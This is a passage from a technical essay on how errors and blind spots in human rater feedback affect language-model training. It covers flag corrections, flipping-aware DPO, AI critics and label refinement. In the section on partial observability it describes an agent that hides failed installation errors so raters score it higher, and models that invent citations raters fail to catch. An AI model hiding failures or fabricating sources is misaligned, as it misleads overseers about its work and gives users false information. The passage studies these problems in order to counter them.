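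The guarantee doesn't apply here because the miss rate peaks on a clear case instead of a borderline one. In the theory, "borderline" refers to the true label, and a fully informed judge would easily recognize an invented citation as bad. Raters find it hard because they haven't looked it up. The ranking result depends on outputs being harder for raters the closer they are to the boundary between good and bad.

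### Treating flags as positives and everything else as unlabelled

Another approach is to treat unflagged outputs as unlabeled instead of assuming that raters judged them acceptable. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data in which some positive examples have labels and every other example could be positive or negative. One of their illustrations is medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a record that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

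For flags, "positive" means bad. The central quantity is the propensity, e(x), the probability that raters flag a bad output with features x, which equals 1 − m(x). The standard setting assumes no false flags, so the chance of a flag is q(x) = e(x)p(x), and dividing it by the propensity gives p(x), the chance that the output is bad.

The most common assumption is that labelled examples are "selected completely at random", meaning e(x) has the same value, c, for every positive example. This is class-conditional noise with a false-flag rate of zero. It preserves the ranking, because q(x) is c times p(x). But even under this assumption, the flags alone don't determine c. If raters flag 30% of outputs, perhaps 30% are bad and they caught them all, or perhaps 60% are bad and they caught half.

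*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) proposed a weaker assumption called "selected at random". The propensity can depend on the output's features, but once those are fixed, it can't depend on how likely the output is to be bad. Raters who catch 95% of rude answers and 10% of invented citations satisfy this assumption if the features distinguish the two faults. The flagged outputs are then an unrepresentative sample of the bad ones. In the running example, invented citations make up 25% of the bad outputs but only about 3% of the bad outputs that raters flag.

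Bekker and Davis also describe a stricter assumption, that clearer positives are more likely to have labels. This assumption preserves the ranking, and researchers have used it to identify reliable negatives, which are unlabelled examples that look less likely to get a label than any labelled example. But if raters had a blind spot for invented citations and never flagged them, such a method would select answers containing them as reliable examples of good outputs.

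### Weighting flags by how rare they are

If raters flag one in ten invented citations, each flag stands for ten bad outputs, nine of which they missed. Bekker and colleagues turn this into a propensity-weighted risk (the risk is the average loss that training minimises). The replacement losses for flagged and unflagged outputs are

F = (1/e)ℓ(bad) + (1 − 1/e)ℓ(good)

U = ℓ(good)

This is the backward correction with a = 0 and m = 1 − e(x), so on average it equals the loss on true labels. A flagged rude answer counts as 1.05 bad outputs and minus 0.05 good ones, and a flagged invented citation counts as 10 bad outputs and minus 9 good ones. Raters in the running example correctly flag 285 rude answers and 10 invented citations, and the weights turn these into the true counts of 300 and 100.

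The weight 1/e grows without limit as e, the chance of a flag, approaches zero. In the table, developers use flags to estimate how many outputs in a group of 100 are bad, when all of them are. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate, which measures how far it typically is from 100.

| Chance of a flag, e | Weight of each flag | Expected flags | Typical error of the estimate |
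|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 95 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 316 |

At a propensity of 0.01, raters have a 37% chance of flagging none of the 100, which makes the estimate zero. The estimate is still right on average, but only because it is sometimes 200 or 300. At a propensity of exactly zero, there are no flags to weight. Bekker and colleagues give a bound on this sampling error, but it does not reflect this problem, because it uses the largest unweighted loss, while the weighted losses can vary 1/e times as much.

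Mistakes about the propensity also matter more when the propensity is low. Bekker and colleagues show that each bad output counts, on average, as e/ê bad outputs, where e is the true propensity and ê is the assumed one. If the developers assume 0.90 for rude answers instead of 0.95, they estimate 317 rude answers instead of 300. If they make an error of the same size for invented citations, assuming 0.05 instead of 0.10, they estimate 200 instead of 100.

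Ignoring false flags is also risky here. They make up only 12 of the 307 flags in the running example, but a false flag on an answer with genuine references would count as ten bad outputs. If raters wrongly flagged four of 200 good answers with genuine references, those flags would add 40 bad outputs that don't exist. Menon and colleagues' version of the loss avoids this by including a(x), but this adds another unknown rate.

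### Learning the propensities from the data

Developers rarely know the propensities. Bekker and colleagues explain that developers can't learn them from flags without further assumptions, because if every output can have any propensity, an unflagged output could always be either good or bad but missed by the rater. They therefore assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than the classifier uses. For example, whether an answer is bad might depend on everything in it, while raters' attention might depend only on its length and whether it has references.

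If those few features have few possible combinations, developers can group the outputs by combination. All bad outputs within a group have the same propensity, so the simpler assumption of complete randomness holds there. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features, and training on each group separately wastes data. Bekker and colleagues therefore use expectation–maximisation, a standard method for data with hidden values, to train two models together: a classifier that estimates p(x) and a propensity model that estimates e(x).

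The method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current models to estimate how likely each output is to be bad. Flagged outputs count as certainly bad, and for an unflagged output the probability is

p(1 − e)/(1 − pe)

The method then retrains the classifier on these probabilities. It also retrains the propensity model to predict flags, weighting each output by its probability of being bad. If the classifier gives an answer a 50% chance of being bad, the absence of a flag lowers that estimate to 5% when the propensity is 0.95, but only to 47% when it is 0.10. So if the method has learned that raters don't check references, the absence of a flag on them barely changes its estimate.

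Bekker and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of text, images and tables. They added artificial features to each dataset and made the chance of a label depend on them. Their method ranked examples significantly better than two methods that assumed a constant propensity, and better than treating every unlabelled example as negative. It also recovered the propensities fairly accurately on all but one dataset. Treating unlabelled examples as negative sometimes beat the constant-propensity methods. Bekker and colleagues attributed this to those methods getting the number of positives right but misidentifying which examples were positive.

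However, the researchers gave the method the features that determined the propensity, and the propensities ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.2, one in five positives is labeled on average, so the experiment tested fairly heavy omission, but nothing close to that of a fault raters catch 1% of the time.

### Flipping-aware DPO

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, apply a similar idea to comparisons. In their method, flipping-aware DPO, each comparison x has its own flip rate ε(x). If p is the language model's probability for the recorded choice, the loss is

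−log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)]

This is the forward correction with a flip rate that varies. A second, much smaller model predicts ε(x) using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It uses three types of feature:

- the length of the two answers, because long answers are more tiring to judge;
- their perplexity, a measure of how improbable the language model finds the text, because people tend to find such text harder to understand;
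- the scores that the language model implicitly gives the two answers, because a small gap suggests a close call.

For each type, the model uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the answers doesn't change the predicted flip rate.

Training starts with a short period of ordinary DPO, and then alternates between updating the flip-rate model and updating the language model. The correction multiplies the push that plain DPO would give each comparison by

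(1 − 2ε)p/[(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

When the flip rate ε is 0.2, a comparison keeps 73% of its weight in training if the language model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability, but only 23% if the model gives it 10%. At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero. Above 0.5 it becomes negative, so training moves the model towards the opposite of the recorded choice. Robust DPO uses one flip rate below 0.5 for the whole dataset, so it can never reverse the consistently wrong preferences that blind spots produce. Flipping-aware DPO can reverse them if it learns a high enough flip rate for those comparisons.

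Xu and colleagues tested the method on structured errors. They built a logistic model that gave each comparison a flip probability based on the features above, and reversed every comparison with a probability of at least 0.8. They adjusted the model so that this reversed a chosen share of the data. To make the test harder, they gave the method only the length features. The table shows the percentage of unaltered test comparisons in which the trained models preferred the right answer. UltraFeedback and HH_Golden are preference datasets, and ROPO is another method designed to tolerate noise.

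| Model and dataset | Share reversed | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0 | 64.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 |
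| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 |

With 40% of the comparisons reversed according to a rule, robust DPO does about as badly as plain DPO, while flipping-aware DPO loses little or nothing. Flipping-aware DPO also improved the larger models' answers. At 40% reversal, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting point in 68.5% of GPT-4o's judgements with flipping-aware DPO and 56.1% with plain DPO. Mistral-7B did so in 59.0% and 35.4%, respectively.

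The simulated flips favoured the method, though, because they came from the same kind of logistic model that the method fits, and length was one of the features that caused them. With only the natural errors in UltraFeedback to correct, the method predicted preferences better than plain DPO, but the model trained with it did not write better answers (its win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for plain DPO).

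The initial period of ordinary DPO was also important. On HH_Golden with 20% of comparisons reversed, accuracy was 97–99% with it and 77–85% without it. The theory also suggests that this period matters. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip-rate model converges quickly to the right answer, but the proof assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences.

### Looking for suspicious labels

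Other methods drop the features and estimate directly which labels are wrong. If the overall flip rate is ε and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the record is a flip:

ε(1 − p)/[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With a flip rate of 20%, the chance that a recorded choice was flipped is 3% if the model gives that choice a probability of 90%, and 69% if the model gives it 10%. Training can then give less weight to comparisons whose labels look wrong, or reverse them. The two methods that did best in Luo and colleagues' experiments work in a similar way, but Luo and colleagues tested them only on random errors.

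R3M, a 2024 method from Bukharin and colleagues, assumes that errors are sparse. Xu and colleagues describe this approach as fitting a model of the noise together with the reward model. Sparsity is plausible for occasional slips, but 90 missed citations out of 100 are not sparse among citations, even if they are rare in the whole dataset.

Another group of methods uses the order in which neural networks learn. Networks tend to pick up general patterns first and memorise odd examples later, so labels with a high loss early in training are likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that these methods can also discard correct labels.

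When raters share a blind spot, methods that assume the same flip rate for every label would throw out correct labels. If raters never check references, a model trained on their choices learns to give B, the answer with the invented citation, a 73% chance of winning. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, Bayes' rule then gives each label favouring B an 8% chance of being wrong, and each label favouring A a 40% chance. But an informed judge would usually choose A, so giving those labels less weight would make the model's preference for invented citations even stronger.

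### When the errors agree with each other

All of these methods look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data, and a fault that raters consistently miss produces no such conflict. This is the main objection to modelling error rates that vary, and it applies to flipping-aware DPO too. The probability that flipping-aware DPO predicts for the recorded choice, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), stays the same if p becomes 1 − p and ε becomes 1 − ε. In the example, raters choose B 73% of the time either because B is better and they never err, or because A is better and they always err. Both explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Starting training with ordinary DPO would lead the method to the first explanation, and from there no change to the flip rates could improve the fit.

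The method probably coped so well with 40% of the comparisons being wrong because the simulated flips contradicted the other 60%. If raters prefer clear and accurate answers in most comparisons but not in those of a certain length, a model that has learned what a good answer looks like can detect a problem with that group. Invented citations create no such inconsistency if raters prefer them wherever they appear. Xu and colleagues also assume that errors usually come from outside the judgement itself, such as from distraction or tampering, and treat what raters intend as the truth. Under that assumption, B is the right answer if raters sincerely prefer it.

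Flags have the same ambiguity, because a low flag rate can mean either few bad answers or many misses. The reply is that developers usually know something about how the errors arise, which can help them distinguish the two. Suppose that raters' attention depends on whether an answer has references, but not on what the references are. Among answers with references, raters flag 10% of those that cite a nonexistent journal and 3% of the rest, and they never flag a good answer. All the answers in the first group are bad, so their flag rate equals the propensity, 0.10. The same propensity applies to the other answers, so 3%/10%, or 30%, of them must be bad, including those the raters missed.

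Developers don't have to know which group is entirely bad. Several of the methods that Bekker and colleagues build on assume only that such a group exists, and then attribute as many of the missing labels as possible to a low propensity. Assuming that similar outputs have similar propensities can also help, because a model can then apply what it learns from one group to another that has too few flags. That assumption seems reasonable for references to books and references to articles, but not for rude answers and invented citations, whose miss rates are 5% and 90%.

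The answer depends heavily on the assumption, however. If only half of the most-flagged group were bad, the true propensity would be 0.20, and 15% of the other answers would be bad instead of 30%. If raters recognised nonexistent journals more easily than other false references, and caught only 4% of the latter, the figure would be 75%. The flags would be the same in all three cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as expert checks on a small sample, to choose between them. They also need to have thought of using references as a feature. Length and perplexity would be poor substitutes, since an invented citation can be as short and fluent as a real one.

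## The case that labels alone cannot recover what raters never see

Every correction so far relies on raters flagging bad outputs more often than good ones. If raters can't tell an invented citation from a real one, they flag both at the same rate, and no calculation on the flags can separate the two. On this view, developers have to change what raters see.

### Two worlds with the same flags

Suppose that raters in the running example miss 98% of invented citations instead of 90%, and so flag them only as often as they flag good answers by accident. Then m + a = 1, and for answers with references the noise transition matrix has two identical rows:

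| True label | Recorded: no flag | Recorded: flag |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Invented citation | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A matrix with two equal rows has no inverse, so backward correction is impossible. The formula for the share of bad outputs becomes (0.02 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.98 − 0.02), which is zero divided by zero. Forward correction also fails, because it predicts a flag with probability 0.02p̂ + 0.02(1 − p̂), which is 0.02 for every value of p̂. A model that classifies all these answers as bad therefore fits the flags as well as one that classifies them all as good.

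Two sets of 1,000 outputs can therefore have different true labels and produce the same data:

| True kind | World 1: outputs | World 1: expected flags | World 2: outputs | World 2: expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 12 | 700 | 14 |
| Rude | 300 | 285 | 300 | 285 |
| Invented citations | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 299 | 1,000 | 299 |

The two worlds also match on individual answers. In both, each answer with references has a 2% chance of a flag, whatever its length, topic or wording, so looking at the features of the outputs doesn't help distinguish the worlds. Collecting more flags would only measure the 2% more precisely. Giving invented citations a separate label doesn't help either, because their row in the three-label table becomes 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, the same as the row for good outputs.

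Without exact equality, the correction is possible but very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-flag rate. If raters caught one more invented citation in a hundred, the miss rate would be 97% and the inverse would exist, but each flag would count as 98 bad outputs and minus 97 good ones. If the false-flag rate were really 3% and the developers assumed 2%, the formula would classify every good answer as bad.

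### Comparisons that fit perfectly

Comparisons have the same problem, even though the Bradley–Terry formula makes predictions about them that developers can check. Suppose there is also an answer C that cites a real reference, alongside the earlier answers A (which admits that it has no source) and B (which invents one). Raters who never look up references can't tell B from C.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | B beats A | C beats A | C beats B |
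|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Fully informed judge | 0 | −1 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 88% |

Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds of C beating B to equal the log-odds of C beating A minus the log-odds of B beating A. For the raters this gives 1 − 1 = 0, or a 50% chance that C beats B. For the informed judge it gives 1 − (−1) = 2, or an 88% chance. Both sets of preferences fit the formula perfectly, so the raters' choices would show none of the usual signs of bad data. A reward model trained on those choices would predict the raters' future choices as well as the formula allows, and the raters would agree with one another as much as informed judges do.

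This argument holds only if all raters share the gap. If 5% of them looked up references, C would beat B in 51.9% of comparisons, whereas the formula would predict 52.9% from the other two pairs. Developers would need about ten thousand comparisons between B and C to notice a difference this small, though recording which rater made each choice would make it much easier to spot. They would still have to decide whether the 5% or the 95% were right.

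### Judging what seems to have happened

Lang and colleagues give the general theory of raters who see only part of what a model did. In their theory, raters assign a probability to each possible version of events that fits what they saw. They score what they saw by its average value under those probabilities, and choose between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Their main example is an AI agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. Raters see only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with an added instruction that discards error messages. With values that match one of their experiments, installing only the drivers is worth 1, installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11, a failed CUDA installation is worth −4, and a failure that the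 agent hid is worth −5.

A log that reports the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent stopped there, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If raters consider these equally likely, the log looks worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2. That is bad, but better than the −4 of a visible failure, so hiding errors pays. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Value to the raters |
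|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Raters would have to be very suspicious to remove the incentive to hide failures. If they judge a failure to be worse by r when it is hidden, the agent benefits from hiding it until they are more than 5/(5 + r) sure that a silent log hides a failure. With r = 1, that threshold is 83%. If raters mind only the failure and not the hiding, r is zero and they would have to be certain. In simulations with many values of r and levels of suspicion, the agent's behaviour changed exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

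Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The agent makes raters overestimate its results by more than the truly best behaviour would, so it looks better to them. In the opposite failure, which they call "overjustification", the agent makes raters underestimate it less but gets worse results. In their example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for it. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which raters dislike reading. If raters doubt that a log with no trace of NumPy means success, training favours detailed logging, although installing NumPy without it would have been better. If they assume success too readily, training favours not trying to install NumPy at all.

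They prove that whenever standard training prefers a behaviour that isn't truly best, that behaviour involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that what happened fully determines what raters see. The result also covers DPO. Invented citations are a clear case of deceptive inflation, because they make an answer look better sourced than it is. An answer padded with quotations to prove that its sources exist would be overjustified if the reader wanted only a two-sentence answer.

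### What choices reveal when developers know the belief

The training method discussed so far treats raters as if they saw everything. Lang and colleagues also ask what would happen if developers knew the raters' belief and built it into the training.

Suppose raters suspect that one reference in ten is invented but cannot tell which. Their choices then reveal only an average, 0.9 times the value of a real reference plus 0.1 times the value of an invented one. If a real reference is worth 1 and an invented one −1, the average is 0.8. Values of 0.7 and 1.7 also give 0.8, so a score that ranks invented references above real ones fits the same choices.

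In general, they prove that unlimited comparisons determine the true values up to a constant and any change that leaves all of these averages the same. They call the undetermined part the ambiguity, and its size depends on the situation. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Raters' choices therefore reveal only the average value of those two cases, and a scoring rule that gives an enormous reward to success with hidden errors is consistent with all the feedback. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the total value is a sum over steps and raters see enough other combinations of those steps for developers to work out the values that a silent log mixes together.

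This is encouraging for label correction, because a rater's limited view doesn't always destroy the information. In experiments with a simulated rater, using four settings taken from these examples, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the rater's belief into account found it in three. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successes also had some ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

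If the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the values, a small enough error in the rater's assumed belief provably causes only a small error in the inferred values. If there is ambiguity, knowing the belief may not help at all, and in one case some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard training does. A more practical problem is that the simulated rater's belief was a short table of probabilities. Real raters don't hold a probability for every sequence of events that might have produced an answer, and nobody could write one down for them.

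### How one noticed fault can help

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace these beliefs about whole sequences with a simpler assumption, that people judge an output by a limited number of features. The output's true value is the sum of each feature's strength times its worth. A rater's score is the same sum, calculated with the strengths the rater believes are present.

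One of their examples is a reviewer who scores four blocks of computer code. The reviewer believes the features to have these strengths:

| Code block | Security vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. Because the first column is all zeros, the worth of a vulnerability never affects the scores, so a scoring rule that rewards vulnerabilities fits the scores as well as one that punishes them.

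If we add a fifth block that is as valid as block 4 and has a vulnerability the reviewer does notice, its score minus block 4's score is exactly how much a vulnerability changes the score. Developers can then mark down block 4, even though the reviewer gave it a good score.

More generally, Lang and Forré show that feedback determines the true values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that raters have believed they were seeing. Raters therefore have to notice each kind of fault at least sometimes. This is much weaker than requiring them to notice it every time, and it resembles the condition that m + a stay below 1. However, the example assumes that scores contain no random errors. If raters also flagged 2% of good outputs by accident, one caught vulnerability wouldn't be enough.

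The example also assumes developers know that block 4 contains a vulnerability and that the reviewer missed it. If they can get this information for every block, they hardly need the reviewer to look for vulnerabilities, only to judge how bad they are. Lang and Forré suggest getting this information from AI models. One capable model would represent what an output really contains, and a second would represent what raters think it contains. Developers would find the weights that best predict raters' scores from the second model's internal representation, then apply the same weights to the first model's.

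The second model is the difficult part, because it has to miss what raters miss. Lang and Forré offer three ideas: show the capable model only what raters saw, instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. The first works only if raters miss a fault because they lack information, not because they fail to understand what they see. The other two depend on the model missing the same faults as people, and there is no particular reason an early version of a language model should be bad at the same things as a hurried rater. Lang and Forré's proposal is purely theoretical, and they call the choice of the second model its most speculative part.

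### Telling values from mistakes

An older version of this problem appears in work on inferring what people want from what they do. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that we know what a person would do in every possible situation. Working out what the person wants would still be hard, because people make mistakes, and separating mistakes from wants requires a model of the mistakes. Predictive accuracy doesn't help choose that model, since the most accurate predictor of a person's behaviour reproduces the mistakes too. Similarly, a perfect predictor of raters' flags would predict that they will pass invented citations, but developers still wouldn't know whether those raters would object if they knew the citations were invented.

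Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the argument mathematical in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). Someone who keeps choosing B may want B and choose well, or want A and reliably choose the opposite of what they want, or want nothing and choose B out of habit. All three produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations can be just as simple as the sensible one, so choosing the simplest may not identify the right one. Flipping-aware DPO runs into the same difficulty. Lang and colleagues accept that nobody can learn people's values and their way of choosing together without further assumptions.

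The usual reply is that the assumptions can be modest. For example, developers might assume that raters judge correctly when they know all the relevant facts. Developers could then learn what raters value from the cases where raters know those facts, and apply those values to the cases where they don't, as in the example of the noticed vulnerability.

Another reply is that raters can explain themselves. A rater who is told that a reference doesn't exist will probably want to change the verdict. The second verdict is just more behaviour, and treating it as the one that counts requires an assumption. But the definition of a true label already includes that assumption, because a true label is what a fully informed, careful judge would say.

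These replies seem to me, on balance, to be enough for invented citations.

Nobody doubts that false citations are bad, so raters only need to know which citations are false. The older argument still applies to faults on which informed people disagree and to faults that nobody has thought of.

### Giving raters more to go on

If a fact is missing, the obvious remedy is to supply it. This works as long as the feedback, even if still imperfect, makes the two rows of the matrix differ.

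For example, suppose a helper points out 60% of invented citations, raters accept those warnings, and raters still flag the remaining ones by accident at the same rate as before. The miss rate m falls from 98% to 39%. Suppose the helper's false alarms also make raters wrongly flag another 5% of good answers, raising the false-flag rate a from 2% to about 7%. Then 1 − m − a is 0.54 instead of zero, and the backward correction counts each flag as a manageable 1.7 bad outputs. Better feedback and statistical correction therefore complement each other.

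Sometimes raters only need a better view. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and evaluators who mistook this for a grasp rewarded it. A second camera angle would have shown the difference. Lang and colleagues mention two other options: combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones, and letting raters question the model about what they can't see. The second requires getting honest answers from the model, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

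Giving raters more time is less certain to help. In an OpenAI experiment on reviewing code, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they still missed many bugs that AI models caught.

### AI-written critiques

That experiment tested CriticGPT, a model that reads a question and an answer and comments on the answer's faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a GPT-4-family model using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Relying on human feedback is a problem here because raters who can't see a bug also can't tell whether a critique has missed it.

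Their solution was to have contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could judge whether a critique had found it. To keep the bugs difficult, they also checked that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. (Planted bugs can also serve to measure miss rates, which is a separate use.)

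On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than contractors did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with natural errors, they preferred model-written critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

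The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They also wrote more complete critiques than contractors working without help. However, the study compares critiques, and a rater still has to turn a critique into a flag or a choice. Its models date from 2024, so critics built on today's models would probably catch more.

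Assisted rating predates CriticGPT. Lang and Forré cite work from 2022 in which model-written critiques of summaries helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also describe debate, in which a second model criticises the first's criticism and a person judges between them. Experiments suggest that debate can help people find the right answer, although McAleese and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions about short stories the judges hadn't read. This setup is a good model of raters who lack information, but not of raters who have the information and don't understand it.

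### Whether the helper shares the gap

A critic only helps with raters' blind spots if it doesn't share them. The CriticGPT study's best evidence that critics can catch what raters miss is that they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". Most of those tasks didn't involve code, which the critics had been trained on, so the critics found at least some errors that nobody had specifically taught them to find.

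The main tests are less informative about faults that every rater misses. A contractor had already noticed each of the natural errors in these tests, so none was a fault of that kind. Inserted bugs avoid that problem, but contractors can only insert faults they can think of. The critic was also trained on the contractors' ratings, so it could learn to leave out true criticisms that they found unconvincing.

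People working with an AI critic may also miss what the critic misses. When contractors edited a CriticGPT critique, they often kept or deleted its comments but less often added new ones. Their edits therefore did more to remove false alarms than to catch problems the critic had missed.

A critic that checks for invented citations using only the text may accept a reference because it sounds plausible, just as raters do. One that searches a library catalogue uses evidence that raters didn't have, so its mistakes are less likely to coincide with theirs. But if it still missed every false reference that combined a real author with a made-up title, the two rows would again be equal for those references.

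### Iterative label refinement

Another proposal keeps the same raters but uses their judgements differently. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) point out that raters' errors on complex tasks tend to be systematic, and that methods designed for random errors may not handle them well. They studied the usual two-stage training, in which a model first imitates example answers, called demonstrations, and then uses DPO to learn from comparisons.

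To get unreliable supervision on tasks with known answers, the researchers had small language models write the demonstrations and make the comparisons used to train larger models. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The larger models became more accurate than the demonstrations they imitated, but direct preference optimization (DPO) on the comparisons then improved them little or not at all. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, the models learned the errors in the comparisons. When it was strong, they couldn't change enough to correct what they had picked up from bad demonstrations. DPO did improve the models when the comparisons were always correct.

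Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half that it didn't train on, so that it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the rater to choose between each new answer and the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lost, up to a limit (15% of the dataset per round in the main experiments), starting with the choices the rater was most confident about.
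5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised set, and repeat.

This beat DPO in all four settings with simulated supervisors. The comparisons mattered, because replacing demonstrations without asking the rater made the models worse.

Ye and colleagues then tested refinement with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One participant had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps, and another rater replaced this with a correct explanation written by the model. Over two rounds, refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. But the results most resembled simulations with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that people found the comparisons fairly easy even in a hurry. The study measured the trained models' quality, not how much the raters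 missed, so it doesn't show that refinement makes raters miss fewer faults.

There is good reason to doubt that letting raters vote to replace demonstrations would help with a blind spot. The demonstrations improve only if raters choose the better answer more than half the time. Raters who never check references prefer an answer with an invented citation to one that admits it has no source 73% of the time. Given 100 honest demonstrations, each paired with an alternative that has an invented citation, they would vote to replace about 73.

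## What an average error rate does when the misses fall on one kind

Corrections for known error rates assume that raters miss every kind of bad output equally often. If they don't, developers can still use the average miss rate in the same formulas, as Cai and colleagues suggest. This gives the right total number of bad outputs, but it can assign nearly all the missed ones to the wrong kind.

### The right total in the wrong places

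In the running example, the average miss rate m is 0.2625 and the false-flag rate a is 0.02, so the estimated probability that an output is bad is

(q − 0.02)/0.7175

where q is the probability that raters flag it.

| True kind | Outputs | Chance of a flag | Corrected estimate | True value | Bad outputs after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rude | 300 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1 | 389 |
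| Invented citations | 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 400 |

The correction adds back 105 missed outputs, which is the correct total, but it classifies 104 of them as rude and one as an invented citation. Raters actually missed 15 rude outputs and 90 invented citations. The split is wrong because a constant correction multiplies what raters already flag, which is mostly rudeness.

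The total comes out right however unevenly the misses fall. If raters miss a particular kind at rate m_k, the formula counts each output of that kind as

(1 − m_k − a)/(1 − m − a)

bad outputs. Since m is the average of m_k over all the bad outputs, the overcounts and undercounts cancel. A developer who only wants to know how many bad outputs a model produces can therefore use the average, as long as the mix of faults stays the same.

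Training changes the mix, though. Suppose it turns nine-tenths of the rude outputs into good ones and leaves the invented citations unchanged. Raters would then miss 70% of the remaining 130 bad outputs and flag about 56 outputs in all. With the old average, the formula would estimate 50 bad outputs instead of 130. Miss rates also drift in real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic verifiers, cites a verifier whose miss rate on wrong answers rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was checking got stronger.

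A trained classifier can't keep the right total, because it can't predict a probability of 1.30. With forward correction, predicting that an output is certainly bad amounts to predicting a flag 73.75% of the time. Raters flag rude outputs 95% of the time, so the best available prediction for them is 1. The prediction for invented citations stays at 0.11, and the total falls to 311, only four more than the number of flags. Backward correction leads to the same predictions, but its loss on rude outputs has no lower limit.

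When raters miss almost all of one kind of bad output, correcting with the average error rate lowers the estimate when it should raise it. The formula lowers the estimate for any output that raters flag less often than a/(m + a), which is 7.1% in the example. If raters caught only 5% of invented citations, the average miss rate would rise to 27.5%, and the correction would lower the estimated chance that these outputs are bad from 5% to 4.3%.

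### One rate cannot change the ranking

The estimates might be wrong and still be useful if the correction at least moved invented citations up relative to other outputs. It can't. For any two outputs x and y, the difference between their corrected estimates is

[q(x) − q(y)]/(1 − m − a)

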